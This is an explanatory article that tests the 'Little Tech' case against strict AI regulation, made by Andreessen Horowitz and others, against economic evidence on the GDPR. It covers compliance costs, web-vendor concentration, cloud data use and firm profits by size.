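# GDPR compliance costs and the "Little Tech" argument against strict AI regulation

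## What is the argument, and what does the GDPR require of firms?

The "Little Tech" argument is that strict regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) harms competition. Its advocates hold that only large companies can absorb the cost of heavy legal duties, so rules aimed at the giants end up protecting them from newcomers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) makes this case in Washington and in the American states. The precedent people most often cite is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that the European Union adopted in 2016 and began to enforce on 25 May 2018. Economists have had eight years to study its effects on firms, a longer record than any AI law has.

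### The GDPR's duties and reach

The GDPR governs personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. A firm may collect or use such data only on one of six legal bases. The best known is consent. Others include the need to carry out a contract with the person and the firm's own "legitimate interests", unless the person's interests override them. Using data for a different purpose needs its own justification, so a shop that holds addresses for delivery cannot simply pass them to advertisers. Firms must also keep records of what they process and why, answer people who ask to see or delete their data, assess the dangers of high-risk processing in advance, and report most data breaches to a regulator within 72 hours.

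For the most serious breaches, the GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's global turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. EPICENTER's *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025), a think-tank report critical of EU technology law, gives the usual figure of 4%, but for any firm with turnover below €500 million the maximum is €20 million.

Cloud Security Alliance's *An Actionable Guide to GDPR Compliance for Startups* (2026) notes that the GDPR binds any organisation that processes the data of individuals within the EU, which includes firms based outside Europe. Small firms get only a little relief. The law as adopted exempts organisations with fewer than 250 employees from the record-keeping duty, unless their processing is more than occasional, puts people's rights at risk or involves sensitive data such as health records. An app with daily users processes data more than occasionally, so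 most software startups don't qualify for the exemption. Some duties depend on risk (only certain firms need a data protection officer, for instance), but the core of the law is the same for firms of every size.

### a16z and "regulate use, not development"

a16z, founded in 2009, buys stakes in technology companies from their first funding round to their late growth. Its political programme dates from 5 July 2024, when the firm's founders, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, gave the name Little Tech to startups, as opposed to "Big Tech incumbents", and called bad government policy the "#1 threat" to them. They described how successful companies seek regulatory capture, which means bending the rules to their own benefit, until a wall of regulation stands that no startup can climb.

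That essay conflates two mechanisms. In regulatory capture, an incumbent lobbies for a rule because the rule will hurt its rivals. Unequal compliance costs can also hurt those rivals, even when the law is well meant. The GDPR evidence is almost entirely about unequal compliance costs.

Matt Perault, who joined a16z as head of AI policy in November 2024, turned the programme into a position on AI law. He had previously run a technology policy centre at the University of North Carolina and, before that, worked on policy at Facebook. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) argued that lawmakers should punish harmful uses of AI rather than regulate how models are built. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not set rules for making hammers. Statutes on fraud, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust have no exception for AI,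 so he would start by giving prosecutors the staff and technical training to enforce them. He opposes duties that fall on developers before any harm has occurred, such as impact assessments, audits and published safety protocols.

The obvious objection is that punishment comes too late for some harms. In *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Nathan Labenz gave Perault the example of a laboratory that starts a pandemic, which a fine could not undo. Perault answered that society gives researchers wide latitude even with dangerous viruses because the research also brings cures, and that publishing a safety protocol may do little to prevent accidents. His second point is stronger, but it is a claim about whether particular rules work, and he offered no data for it. On a16z's own podcast, in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, he called existing law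 a good place to start but "probably not where we end".

### The four premises

Put together from its various advocates, the argument with the GDPR in it has four premises:

1. The cost of complying with such laws is largely fixed, so it does not grow in step with the firm.
2. The GDPR imposed costs of this kind.
3. Large firms absorbed them, while small firms lost ground.
4. Strict AI rules would work the same way, and would entrench the large AI laboratories.

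A fixed compliance cost takes up a larger share of a small firm's revenue than of a large firm's. Suppose a law costs every firm $500,000 a year. For a firm with revenue of $2 million, that is 25% of revenue and very likely more than its whole profit. For a firm with revenue of $2 billion, it is 0.025% of revenue.

Few real duties have a purely fixed cost, though. A larger firm has more databases to map, more suppliers to bind by contract and more customers asking to see their files. If compliance costs a fixed sum *F* plus a share *v* of revenue *R*, the burden as a fraction of revenue is *F*/*R* + *v*, and only the *F*/*R* part favours the large firm. With a fixed cost of $100,000 plus 2% of revenue, the small firm now pays $140,000, or 7% of its revenue, and the large one pays $40.1 million, or about 2%. The small firm's proportional burden is therefore about 3.5 times the large firm's,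 down from 1,000 times, and without the fixed cost the two would be equal. The large firm's proportional burden could even be heavier if regulators watched big companies more closely, or if those companies had older and messier systems to repair.

The argument therefore depends on the mix of fixed costs and costs that grow with a firm's size, which differs from duty to duty, as Perault's own examples show. In *Matt Perault on the Little Tech Agenda* (2025), by Frazier, Perault and Patja, a podcast of the legal site Lawfare, he recalled an outside assessment of Facebook's human rights practices. It cost money, and employees had to find the right people for the auditors to talk to and explain the company's procedures. A company of five has far fewer procedures to explain, but it also has nobody whose job is to explain them, and this is the part of his case that holds up best. Many firms in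 a16z's portfolio, he says, have no general counsel and no policy staff, whereas Facebook's policy team grew to several hundred. Someone has to read the law before a firm can know that it has few obligations, and in a startup that may be the engineer who should be building the product.

Perault also wrote *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), an essay on the constitutional limits of state AI laws, with Ramaswamy, a16z's chief legal officer. They note that many AI products are free, so companies can't raise prices to cover compliance costs. Large companies can cover these costs from their other businesses, which a startup with one product doesn't have.

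### Who actually makes the GDPR comparison

For most of his first year at a16z, Perault based his argument on lawyers and engineers and rarely on Europe. Neither his January 2025 essay nor its sequel of 4 February mentions the GDPR. In the sequel, *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, Perault (2025) warned that a patchwork of state laws would burden large platforms but could "cripple Little Tech".

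He was cautious about the GDPR the next day in Technology Policy Institute's *Little Tech, Big Challenges* (2025), a podcast with economists. He said that people ought to know how the EU's AI Act affects European AI development at 6, 12, 18 and 24 months, but doubted they would. He gave the GDPR as an example of the problem. He mentioned several reports by Liad Wagman, an economist who has studied venture investment under the law, but thought the research as a whole was relatively limited for such a big policy. He told his hosts that they probably knew that research better than he did.

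By September 2025 Perault was more willing to use the analogy. He and Ramaswamy wrote "We've seen this before" of rules that favour incumbents, and cited one study of the GDPR in which small companies' profits fell by 12% and large companies' by less than 5%. This is the fullest statement of the analogy under Perault's name, and it takes up a few sentences of a long legal essay. The figures probably come from *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022), a working paper covering 61 countries. The journal version, *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024), puts the loss for technology firms at 2.1% of profits, with no fall in sales. That loss is much smaller than 12%, but the two figures don't conflict, because the 2.1% does not separate small firms from large ones.

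Others have relied much more heavily on the GDPR precedent, some before the debate turned to AI. In the month the GDPR took effect, the libertarian magazine Reason (2018) described an EU regulator who had expected big technology companies to complain about the new law and was worried to find them relaxed about it. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute applied the argument to AI in *AI and privacy rules meant for Big Tech could hurt small businesses* (Los Angeles Times, 2024). She wrote that investment in small firms fell by 36% in the short run after the GDPR while large players gained share in advertising, and warned that American privacy laws and AI licensing would impose similar costs on newcomers. ITIF, a Washington think tank, states the premise of unequal costs most plainly in *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025): large technology firms can best afford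 the GDPR's costs, and small startups cannot bear them.

Vice President JD Vance attacked Europe's regulatory agenda at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. When Kevin Frazier raised the speech on the Lawfare podcast a few days later, Perault argued against regulating models but did not mention the GDPR. His colleague Collin McCune, a16z's head of government affairs, cited a different precedent. In *The Precautionary Empire*, McCune (2025) blamed the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, for the closure of more than a thousand community banks.

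One can also accept the GDPR evidence and reject the conclusion about AI, as the economist Avi Goldfarb roughly did in testimony to Canada's parliament, published on openparliament.ca. He said that the GDPR had reduced innovation and helped the largest companies do better and better, but he judged the Canadian privacy and AI bill under discussion to be friendlier to startups than the European law. In his view, the harm depends on how legislators draft the duties.

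a16z once gave a platform to nearly the opposite forecast. Six weeks before enforcement began, its podcast carried Hawke and Sinofsky (2018), in *What to Know about GDPR*, who argued that the law might give startups an edge over bigger companies. Lisa Hawke ran security and compliance at Everlaw, a company in a16z's portfolio, and Steven Sinofsky was a board partner at the firm. Startups had fewer resources, they granted, but more organisational flexibility, provided they were willing to put in the work. This was a guess made before there was any data, and it does not commit a16z to anything today. Still, the mechanism is a serious rival to the fixed-cost premise: a new firm can design its product around the rules, while an old one has to rebuild.

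### a16z's interests, and the company it keeps

a16z makes its money when startups grow, so it has a direct stake in the rules they face. Birnbaum and Seddiq (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy*, put its assets at $90 billion and describe it as a key adviser to White House officials and Republican congressional aides. It has also given money to Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigns on AI policy. McCune says openly that the firm is active in politics, and maintains that its opponents in the AI safety movement have spent far more over ten years, though he gave no figures. Perault's defence is that the firm's funds run for ten years, which gives it reason to want products people trust and no reason to want a quick boom. That is plausible as far as it goes. A long horizon gives a fund no particular reason to care about harms that fall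 on people who are neither its customers nor its investors.

Critics give more weight to the fact that the largest tech companies often lobby against the same bills, which would be odd if strict rules protected incumbents. The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Neil Richards, writing for WBUR (2026) about privacy law, go further and claim that most of the objections from "small businesses" really come from big tech companies, through small-business groups they fund. They do not accuse a16z of this, and a16z speaks under its own name.

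Perault raised the objection himself on the firm's podcast. He said big and small companies first disagreed over licences for building advanced AI, which some large developers favoured and startups feared. They later agreed on some issues, such as having federal law override state AI laws, but he thought they might split again. McCune agreed that more division might lie ahead, though he also said that a16z is not always fully aligned with the rest of the industry and that most of the industry wants some federal standard. The licensing dispute counts in their favour, because the large firms asked for the very barrier the argument predicts. So does a16z's *Response to the FTC and the DOJ’s Request for Comment* (2026), in which the firm asked the American antitrust agencies to deny any safe harbour to collaborations among companies with market power in concentrated industries. Large incumbents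 have little reason to welcome that request.

Opposition from large companies does not refute the argument, because a rule can cost them money and still hurt their rivals more. But it does suggest that these companies, which know their own markets, expect to lose more from the cost than they would gain from weaker competition. When large and small firms both oppose a bill, the claim that it would entrench the large ones needs separate evidence.

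### What evidence would test the premises

Testing the fixed-cost premise would require data on compliance spending by firms of many sizes, broken down by duty. Perault accepts that such data are scarce. In *The Evidence Gap*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) propose that AI laws include cost estimates from the start, that governments review the results every six to twelve months, and that companies report their costs voluntarily and anonymously. Voluntary reports would need careful handling because a firm that dislikes a law has an incentive to report high costs.

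A simple before-and-after comparison is a misleading test of whether the GDPR caused small firms to lose ground. Suppose European startups close 100 investment deals a month before a law and 90 after it. The law might explain the drop, but so might the world economy. Economists therefore look for a similar group that the law did not affect. If American deals rose from 200 to 220 over the same months, or 10%, European deals on the same trend would have reached 110. They reached 90, so the law's estimated effect is a loss of 20 deals, or about 18%, rather than the 10% drop in the European figures alone. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the affected group. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) used it in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* to estimate that monthly venture deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative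 to the United States.

The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the law. Nobody can observe this directly, but similar trends in the years before the law make it more believable. The GDPR complicates the comparison because it also binds American firms with European users. If the comparison group bears part of the cost, the measured effect is smaller than the true one. Frey and Presidente therefore compare firms according to how much they sell into the EU, wherever they are based.

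Even a clean estimate of a fall in European venture deals shows only that startups raised less money, not whether Google gained. To learn whether it did, researchers have to compare the law's effects on small and large firms or track market shares directly. Applying the findings to AI law also requires data from AI laws, like the data Perault wanted on the AI Act but doubted anyone would collect.

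## Did the GDPR make markets more concentrated?

Economists have tracked market shares under the GDPR most closely in web technology. Web technology vendors are companies whose code websites load for tasks such as showing ads, counting visitors or hosting videos. When someone opens a page, the browser contacts each vendor's servers, so researchers can directly observe which vendors a site uses. Concentration in this market rose when enforcement began. The size of the increase depends on whose browser the researchers imitated, and most of the initial increase had disappeared by the end of 2018.

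### The first week of enforcement

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 websites. They took the 2,000 most visited sites in each of the 28 countries then in the EU, in the United States, in Canada and worldwide, and removed duplicates. They used a program to open each homepage in Chrome and record every outside domain the page contacted, then used a database to match those domains to vendors. The program connected through France so that websites would treat it as a visitor protected by the GDPR. It clicked on nothing, so it never gave consent.

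For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), the working paper behind the article, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg scanned sites once in the two days before the enforcement deadline and 13 more times by 3 December 2018. Just before the deadline, the average site used 14.5 vendors. A week later it used 12.4, a fall of 15%, and about three-quarters of that fall came within days of the deadline. Advertising vendors had the largest fall, at 24%.

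The researchers found no websites unaffected by the law to use as a control group, so these figures compare each site with its own earlier state, and another event in the same week could distort them. But it is hard to think of another event that would make thousands of websites drop vendors over one weekend, and a later check also suggests that the law was the cause. Three months after the deadline, the researchers scanned the same sites as if visiting from the United States and found 1.37 more vendors per site than when visiting as if from France.

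### What a 17% rise in concentration means

The study's main measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all firms:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

Each *s* is a firm's market share in percent, so a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. The researchers had no data on vendors' revenue, so they measured each vendor's share as its share of all links between websites and vendors.

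Suppose three vendors have 50, 30 and 20 links. The HHI is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. Websites then cut back, leaving the vendors with 48, 25 and 12 links, so the total falls 15%, from 100 to 85. The new shares are about 56.5%, 29.4% and 14.1%, and the HHI rises to about 4,250, even though the largest vendor also lost links. If all three had lost 15%, the HHI would have stayed the same.

Real websites behaved much like those in the example. A week after the deadline the HHI for all vendors together had risen by 17%.

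| Market | HHI before | HHI one week after | Change after one week | Change by 3 December 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | 171 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

The 17% increase is a rise of 25 points on a scale of 10,000, which people who quote it rarely mention. The starting level is low because the calculation pools ad servers, video players and visitor counters into one market and treats Google's products as separate vendors. Under the American merger guidelines of the time, a market counted as highly concentrated above 2,500 points, and regulators looked closely at mergers that added 100 or more. By that standard, the rise of 239 points in audience measurement, which Google Analytics already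 dominated, is more worrying than the overall rise of 25. A few small categories, such as customer-service chat tools, became less concentrated.

Nearly all of the overall rise in concentration came from Google and Facebook. Google's share of all links rose from 28.8% to 31.9%, and Facebook's from 3.4% to 3.6%. Without the two companies, the HHI fell by 6%. Both still lost customers. The share of sites using Google Analytics, for example, dropped from 78.3% to 72.0%. Combined with the overall decline in links, the link shares imply that Google lost roughly 5% of its links and that vendors other than Google and Facebook lost nearly a fifth of theirs. Concentration also rose much more among vendors that probably handle personal data (19%) than among the rest (6%), as one would expect if the GDPR caused the rise.

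### The view from California

In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) studied the same industry with a larger and longer dataset. They followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018, using a public archive that loads homepages about twice a month. Because they had a year of data from before the deadline, they could distinguish a sudden drop in vendor use from its long upward trend, which is impossible with a single earlier scan. They also lacked a clean control group.

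Right after the GDPR deadline, EU websites with EU audiences contacted 7.6% fewer outside domains. Websites outside the EU with no EU audience, which the GDPR does not cover, contacted 2.2% fewer. The HHI, a measure of market concentration, rose 1.7%, or 16 points from a base of 951. Google's market share rose about 0.3 percentage points from 29.7%, and the researchers detected no change in concentration when they excluded Google. Google gained 1.4 points in analytics and 0.4 in advertising, but lost 1.1 points in video and audio players.

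The estimated rises of 1.7% and 17% differ partly because Peukert and colleagues count Google as one firm and so start from a much higher index. But counting Google as one firm in the French data too widens the disagreement. Google's share alone would then contribute 28.8² ≈ 829 points before the deadline and 31.9² ≈ 1,018 after it, a rise of nearly 190 points, compared with 16 in Peukert and colleagues' study.

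The more likely reason is the location of the computers that scanned the websites. The archive's computers are in California, and 62% of its websites are outside the EU with no EU audience, so its data mostly show how sites treat people the GDPR doesn't protect. The French scans are therefore better evidence of what happened in Europe, while the archive is better evidence of whether the law changed Google's position worldwide, and it shows only a very small change.

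The vendors that lost the most share in the Californian data were hardly Little Tech either. They include AppNexus and BrightRoll, advertising companies that AT&T and Verizon owned by the end of 2018.

### Why websites kept Google

Johnson and colleagues found that concentration rose by 25 points both on websites that used a known privacy tool, such as a consent pop-up, and on those that didn't. This is evidence against a theory from before the GDPR that consent rules favour famous firms because users will say yes to a name they know. If that were right, concentration should have risen most on sites that asked for consent. Johnson and colleagues also cite a 2018 survey of 1,000 popular European sites, none of which listed its vendors on the first consent screen, so users can hardly have favoured Google over vendors whose names they never saw.

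This test does not cover every advantage that consent might give a large firm. Most internet users already deal with Google directly, and Peukert and colleagues suggest that it can get one broad consent for many services at little extra cost, though nobody has isolated the effect of this advantage.

There is very little evidence in the data that compliance costs drove small vendors out of business. The largest vendor to disappear in the first week had served only 78 websites. By December, 3,375 vendors had disappeared and 3,283 new ones had entered, most of them serving a single site. Websites were choosing among vendors that were still available.

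The remaining explanations are that websites trusted the big vendors to comply or that they thought the big vendors had the better product. Johnson and colleagues offer both as speculation, and their tests don't distinguish between them. One finding supports the product explanation. Among sites that used both Google's ad platform and a rival and then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google, even though Google was harder to work with because it had stayed out of the advertising industry's shared system for passing on users' consent choices.

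Under the GDPR, a website can share liability for what its vendors do with visitors' data, so it may trust a vendor with a large legal department more. Fear of penalties affected how many vendors websites dropped. Sites with only a few European visitors dropped about twice as many vendors as sites whose visitors were mostly European. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because fines depend on global revenue, so a site that earns little from Europe faces the same maximum fine as a site with equal revenue earned mostly there. The data don't show whether fear also affected which vendors they dropped.

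Google's own conduct may also have contributed to its gain. WhoTracks.me, a project that monitors online tracking, reached similar results within months of the deadline. According to Fox Business' *Google consolidated market share after European privacy law*, the project gave three reasons for Google's gain: greater resources for compliance, caution among website owners, and Google using its influence to get publishers to work with fewer ad vendors. The last would be conduct by an incumbent, a matter for antitrust law. The company behind WhoTracks.me made a privacy-focused browser, so it was not a neutral observer of Google.

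These researchers recorded which vendors customers chose, but none measured what any vendor spent on compliance. A small vendor could have spent little and still lost websites that doubted its compliance. The results therefore fit the third premise of the Little Tech argument (small firms lost ground) but don't test the first (the costs are largely fixed). If doubt was the cause, the usual remedy of exempting small vendors from the rules would work badly. It would lower their costs, but it might make them look even riskier to customers who share the liability.

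### After 2018

By 3 December 2018 the average website used as many vendors as before the deadline, and the HHI for the whole market was back within 1% of its starting level. The main exception was advertising, the category regulators had criticised most, where websites still used 6% fewer vendors and concentration was still 6% higher.

Websites restored only about a third of the vendor links they had cut in the first week, and most of the rebound came from new links to vendors that were already on the market. Johnson and colleagues attribute about 1.4% of the rebound to the spread of consent tools. Continued growth in vendor use at the earlier rate of 6% a year would explain another fifth. The researchers speculate that website owners became less careful about compliance because there were no fines. They treat all their later estimates with caution because, without a control group, they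 can't tell whether the GDPR's effect faded or lasted but was hidden by ordinary growth.

*The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on online tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2026) suggests that general growth in tracking hid some of the GDPR's effect. It compares EU publishers with a control group outside the law's reach, using data up to December 2019. Tracking grew in both groups but less in the EU, where publishers ended up with about four fewer trackers each (14.8%) than the comparison implied. The main panel is small, at 294 publishers. The effect on advertising trackers was also limited, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that the effect lasted in advertising. A lasting fall in tracking also does not by itself mean a lasting rise in concentration.

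The most useful later evidence on concentration is in an appendix. Johnson and colleagues scanned the websites in their study again from January 2020 to June 2021. Two events in that period made the GDPR harder to ignore. In autumn 2020 the advertising industry introduced a revised consent system, and websites that adopted it had to review their vendors. Between August and October vendor use fell by 7% and the HHI rose by 24 points. The French data protection regulator then set 1 April 2021 as the start date for enforcing its cookie rules. In the four weeks around that date vendor use fell by a further 3.6% and the HHI rose by 11 points.

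That put the index at about 190, above its 2018 peak of 171. The common summary that the effect disappeared within months is therefore right about 2018 but misleading about later years. However, these too are before-and-after comparisons, and other things were changing in online advertising at the same time.

Concentration may have lasted longer among websites' audiences than among their suppliers. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (Miller, Schmitt and Skiera, 2024) used estimated traffic for 6,286 popular websites, with non-EU users' visits to non-EU sites as the basis for comparison. After three months, the smallest tenth of websites had lost 13.9% of their weekly visits and the largest tenth 3.7%. After 18 months, the losses were 21.5% and 9.0%, so the gap had widened slightly. Size explains only part of the variation, since about a quarter of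 all the websites gained visits. Because the sample covers popular websites, even the smallest ones in it are not startups.

Nobody seems to have tracked vendors' market shares against a proper control group for longer than this. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on web tracking, says only that the GDPR "may have" increased concentration in online advertising, and it relies on earlier studies for that.

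### Was weak enforcement to blame?

Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) accepts that the tech giants became more entrenched under the GDPR, but he blames the regulators. In *Remarks by Johnny Ryan at the CRA "Disrupted Times" Conference in Brussels*, he called the GDPR's rule against freely reusing data for new purposes "Big Tech kryptonite", because it would stop a conglomerate from using the data from one monopoly to build others.

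In the European Policy Centre's *The EU has let US tech giants run riot*, Ryan and Georg Riekeles went further, claiming that enforcing this principle alone would effectively break up every giant American technology firm. They say that regulators did not use it and that European challengers found no room to grow. Ryan wants much the same outcome as a16z but asks for the opposite policy. He presents enforcement as a policy for startups, and he made that case at a European Parliament hearing in September 2024, in remarks the ICCL published as *To scale Europe's SMEs and startups, enforce EU Law*.

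GDPR enforcement was thin. Many American technology companies have their European base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator leads the cases against them. ICCL's *EU Big Tech enforcement reaches crisis point ahead of 5-year anniversary* reports eight final Irish decisions in big investigations in the law's first five years, and only 29 fines and 50 compliance orders in the register of approved decisions by late 2022. Regulators issued no fines over websites' cookie practices until December 2020, when France fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million.

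But concentration in web technology rose when pressure to comply was high, which doesn't fit his account well. It jumped in the GDPR's first week, when websites had most reason to fear fines, faded over the months in which no fines came, and rose again in 2021 around a deadline for tougher enforcement. If lax enforcement had caused the concentration, it should have built up as websites learned that nobody was checking.

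Ryan could fairly reply that the French deadline applied the wrong kind of pressure. It pushed websites to cut ties with outside vendors but did nothing about Google moving data between its own services, which he wants regulators to stop. No regulator has enforced the purpose rule against a large platform in the way he describes, so the claim that doing so would break up the giants remains a legal prediction.

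Miller (2025) reports in *Did EU Data Laws Really Rein in Online Tracking?* that the number of trackers fell after Google was fined €50 million in 2019, but then rebounded. He agrees that the law is under-enforced and notes that regulators lack resources.

Slow enforcement against the largest firms may also have resulted partly from how legislators wrote the law, which would make it hard to blame enforcement alone. Helen Dixon, who headed the Irish regulator until 2024, attributes much of the trouble to the text. She said that the GDPR never set out detailed procedures for cross-border cases, which led to disputes "at every single step" of the early ones, as the Law Society of Ireland's *GDPR not useful for systemic issues* reported in May 2026. She was defending her own record, but the GDPR does lack those procedures.

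The two explanations are compatible. A website that shares visitors' data with an outside ad company takes on a legal risk, which it can remove in an afternoon by deleting some code. Thousands of websites did so in May 2018. A company that moves data between its own services has no outside partner that might withdraw over legal risk, so only a regulator can make it stop. A law that quickly reduces data sharing between companies but slowly reduces it within them will favour companies that own many services, even if compliance costs every firm the same share of its revenue.

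## Did the GDPR hurt small firms more than large ones?

People who cite the GDPR against AI rules often fail to distinguish three claims, namely that the law hurt European firms, that it hurt new firms, and that it hurt small firms more than large ones. Only the last directly supports the Little Tech argument. If the law had cost every firm in Europe 2% of its profit, Europe would be poorer, but Google would be no safer from its rivals. Harm to new firms supports the argument less directly, because startups are potential rivals but large firms might have suffered just as much. Most of the famous GDPR studies test one of the first two claims. Evidence comparing firms by size comes mainly from surveys of compliance spending, a study of cloud computing and a study of profits.

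### What firms spent

The most quoted estimate of GDPR compliance costs ranges from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses (sometimes given as $1.3 million) to $70 million for large ones. Walsh repeats it in *GDPR reduced firms' data and computation use*, an article from MIT's business school. That article is based on *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024), which cites two sources for the range. Its source for the $70 million is *Supercharging HR Data Management*, a brochure by the consultancy Accenture and an unlikely source for the cost of a privacy law.

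The other source, the *IAPP-EY Annual Privacy Governance Report 2018*, is a survey of 550 privacy professionals. Its $1.3 million figure is the average amount that firms of all sizes had already spent on adapting their products. Including the further spending they expected, firms put the total at about $3 million each. The same categories add up to about $0.9 million for firms with fewer than 5,000 employees and $5.6 million for those with 75,000 or more.

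The largest firms in the survey expected to spend about six times as much as the smallest group, whereas the popular range implies about 40 times as much. The lower ratio helps the Little Tech argument, because small firms bear a heavier relative burden when spending rises more slowly with size. IAPP and EY described a "base cost" of privacy compliance that differs little between a company with 5,000 employees and one with 50,000.

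The survey also reports firms' total privacy budgets for 2018 by revenue band. The last column gives a rough estimate of the burden, showing average spending as a share of revenue at the bottom and top of each band.

| Company revenue | Average privacy spending | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | $419,000 | 0.42% or more |
| $100–999 million | $707,000 | 0.07% to 0.71% |
| $1–24 billion | $1,637,000 | 0.007% to 0.16% |
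| $25 billion or more | $1,113,000 | 0.004% or less |

The share falls by a factor of about a hundred from the smallest companies to the largest. This is the best direct support for the premise that compliance costs are largely fixed, but it has serious weaknesses. The budgets cover all privacy work, including work on other laws, and every band except $1–24 billion had few respondents. IAPP, a professional association, recruited respondents from the readers of its own newsletter and kept only those who did privacy work in-house. A startup with no in-house privacy staff, the kind of firm Perault worries about, was therefore unlikely to appear in the survey.

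Surveys that did reach very small firms found costs much lower than $1 million. IT Business Edge's *The Cost of GDPR Compliance* describes one by the security company Netsparker, in which 80% of respondents at firms with one to nine employees expected to spend less than $50,000. That can still be a burden, since $50,000 is 5% of revenue for a firm with revenue of $1 million. Demirer and colleagues cite an EY estimate that the world's 500 largest corporations were on track to spend a total of $7.8 billion, or about $15.6 million each. The smallest of these companies had revenue of $21.6 billion, according to CPO Magazine, so even for that company the average bill would be less than 0.1% of revenue.

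Some of the cost was temporary, especially for large firms. Between the 2017 and 2018 surveys, average privacy spending fell by 70% at companies with 75,000 or more employees, from $7.2 million to $2.2 million, and by 29% at those with fewer than 5,000. Different people answered each year, and few were from the largest companies, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But the pattern suggests that large companies paid for a big clean-up of old systems and then cut back, while smaller companies' spending stayed closer to its original level.

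### Cloud computing and the price of data

Demirer and colleagues had better evidence than surveys. They used billing records from one of the largest cloud providers, which rent storage and processing power to other firms. They compared about 16,000 firms that used only European data centres with about as many that used only American ones, and allowed for different trends by industry and by earlier usage. Usage in the two groups had followed similar trends before the GDPR took effect in May 2018. In the second year after that, the European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than the comparison implied. Storage may still have grown in both groups, but more slowly in Europe, so the European firms did not necessarily delete any data.

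Those two figures concern European firms in general. To compare firms of different sizes, the researchers estimated how much the GDPR had raised each firm's cost of using data. A firm's ratio of computing to storage depends on their relative prices, so if the ratio shifts and cloud prices don't explain it, a hidden cost may. The core of the calculation is

ln(1 + *λ*) = *Δ* / *σ*

Here *λ* is the proportional rise in the cost of data, and *Δ* is the change in the logarithm of the computing-to-storage ratio that prices and industry trends do not explain. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how readily firms replace one input with the other when relative prices change. Estimates of *σ* before the GDPR lie between 0.32 and 0.44, which means that firms do not readily replace data with computing. Even a small unexplained shift in the ratio therefore implies a large change in cost. With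 *σ* at 0.4, a shift of 0.08 gives ln(1 + *λ*) = 0.2, a cost increase of about 22%.

The average increase across firms was 22.4%. It was 28.6% for the smallest fifth of firms, measured by employees, and fell with each step up in size to 14% for the largest fifth. This is a direct test of whether the law burdened small firms more, and it shows that the increase for the smallest fifth was about twice that for the largest.

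The effect on a firm's total costs was much smaller, because most firms spend little on data. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR raised variable production costs by 0.62% for software firms, 0.16% for other services and 0.08% for manufacturers. If the gap between small and large firms were proportionally the same for these costs, the smallest software firms would face an increase of about 0.8% and the largest about 0.4%. A difference of 0.4 percentage points would not by itself keep a startup out of a market.

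The Little Tech argument is about fixed costs, though, and these estimates leave them out. The model captures only costs that grow with the amount of data a firm holds, such as answering customers' requests or insuring against a breach. In the formula *F*/*R* + *v* for the burden as a share of revenue, the simple version of the argument has *v* equal for all firms, but the study found it to be higher for small ones. Fixed costs, *F*, would add to that disadvantage.

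The study also excludes multinationals, so its "largest" firms are domestic European companies, not Google or Microsoft. The researchers think the GDPR probably raised multinationals' data costs by less than the 22.4% average, because multinationals tend to be large, but they did not estimate the increase. Walsh reports that Demirer suggests policymakers consider exemptions based on firm size.

The harshest criticism of this study comes from *Innovation and the GDPR* (2026), a review of the economic research by Nicholas Martin, a political scientist at the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI, and Max von Grafenstein, a legal scholar. They argue that the study "cannot be taken as evidence" that the GDPR slowed data use. The law regulates the processing of personal data, which includes computation, so they see no reason why it should make storage more expensive relative to computing. They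 also find it implausible that manufacturers cut storage most (by 40%, compared with 25% for software firms). Their alternative explanation is that investment in AI took off in the United States from 2018 and stagnated in Europe, which would have increased American cloud use even without the GDPR.

Demirer and colleagues partly answer these objections. They say that if the law also raised the cost of computing, their method captures only how much more the cost of data rose, and so understates the burden. They also suggest that manufacturers may have cut most because data matters least to their products. Neither reply addresses the AI boom, which remains a serious alternative explanation for the 26% gap. But an American boom less obviously explains why the estimated cost of data falls steadily as the size of European firms increases. The first objection is more damaging here, because if the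 GDPR raised large firms' computing costs more than small firms', the method would make large firms look less burdened than they were.

### Profits and sales

A 2022 working paper by Chen, Frey and Presidente made the same comparison with company accounts. It found that firms exposed to the GDPR through their European sales lost 8% of profits and 2% of sales on average. Large technology companies were relatively unaffected on both measures, while small technology companies' profits fell by almost twice the average. This fits the Little Tech argument more closely than any other GDPR finding.

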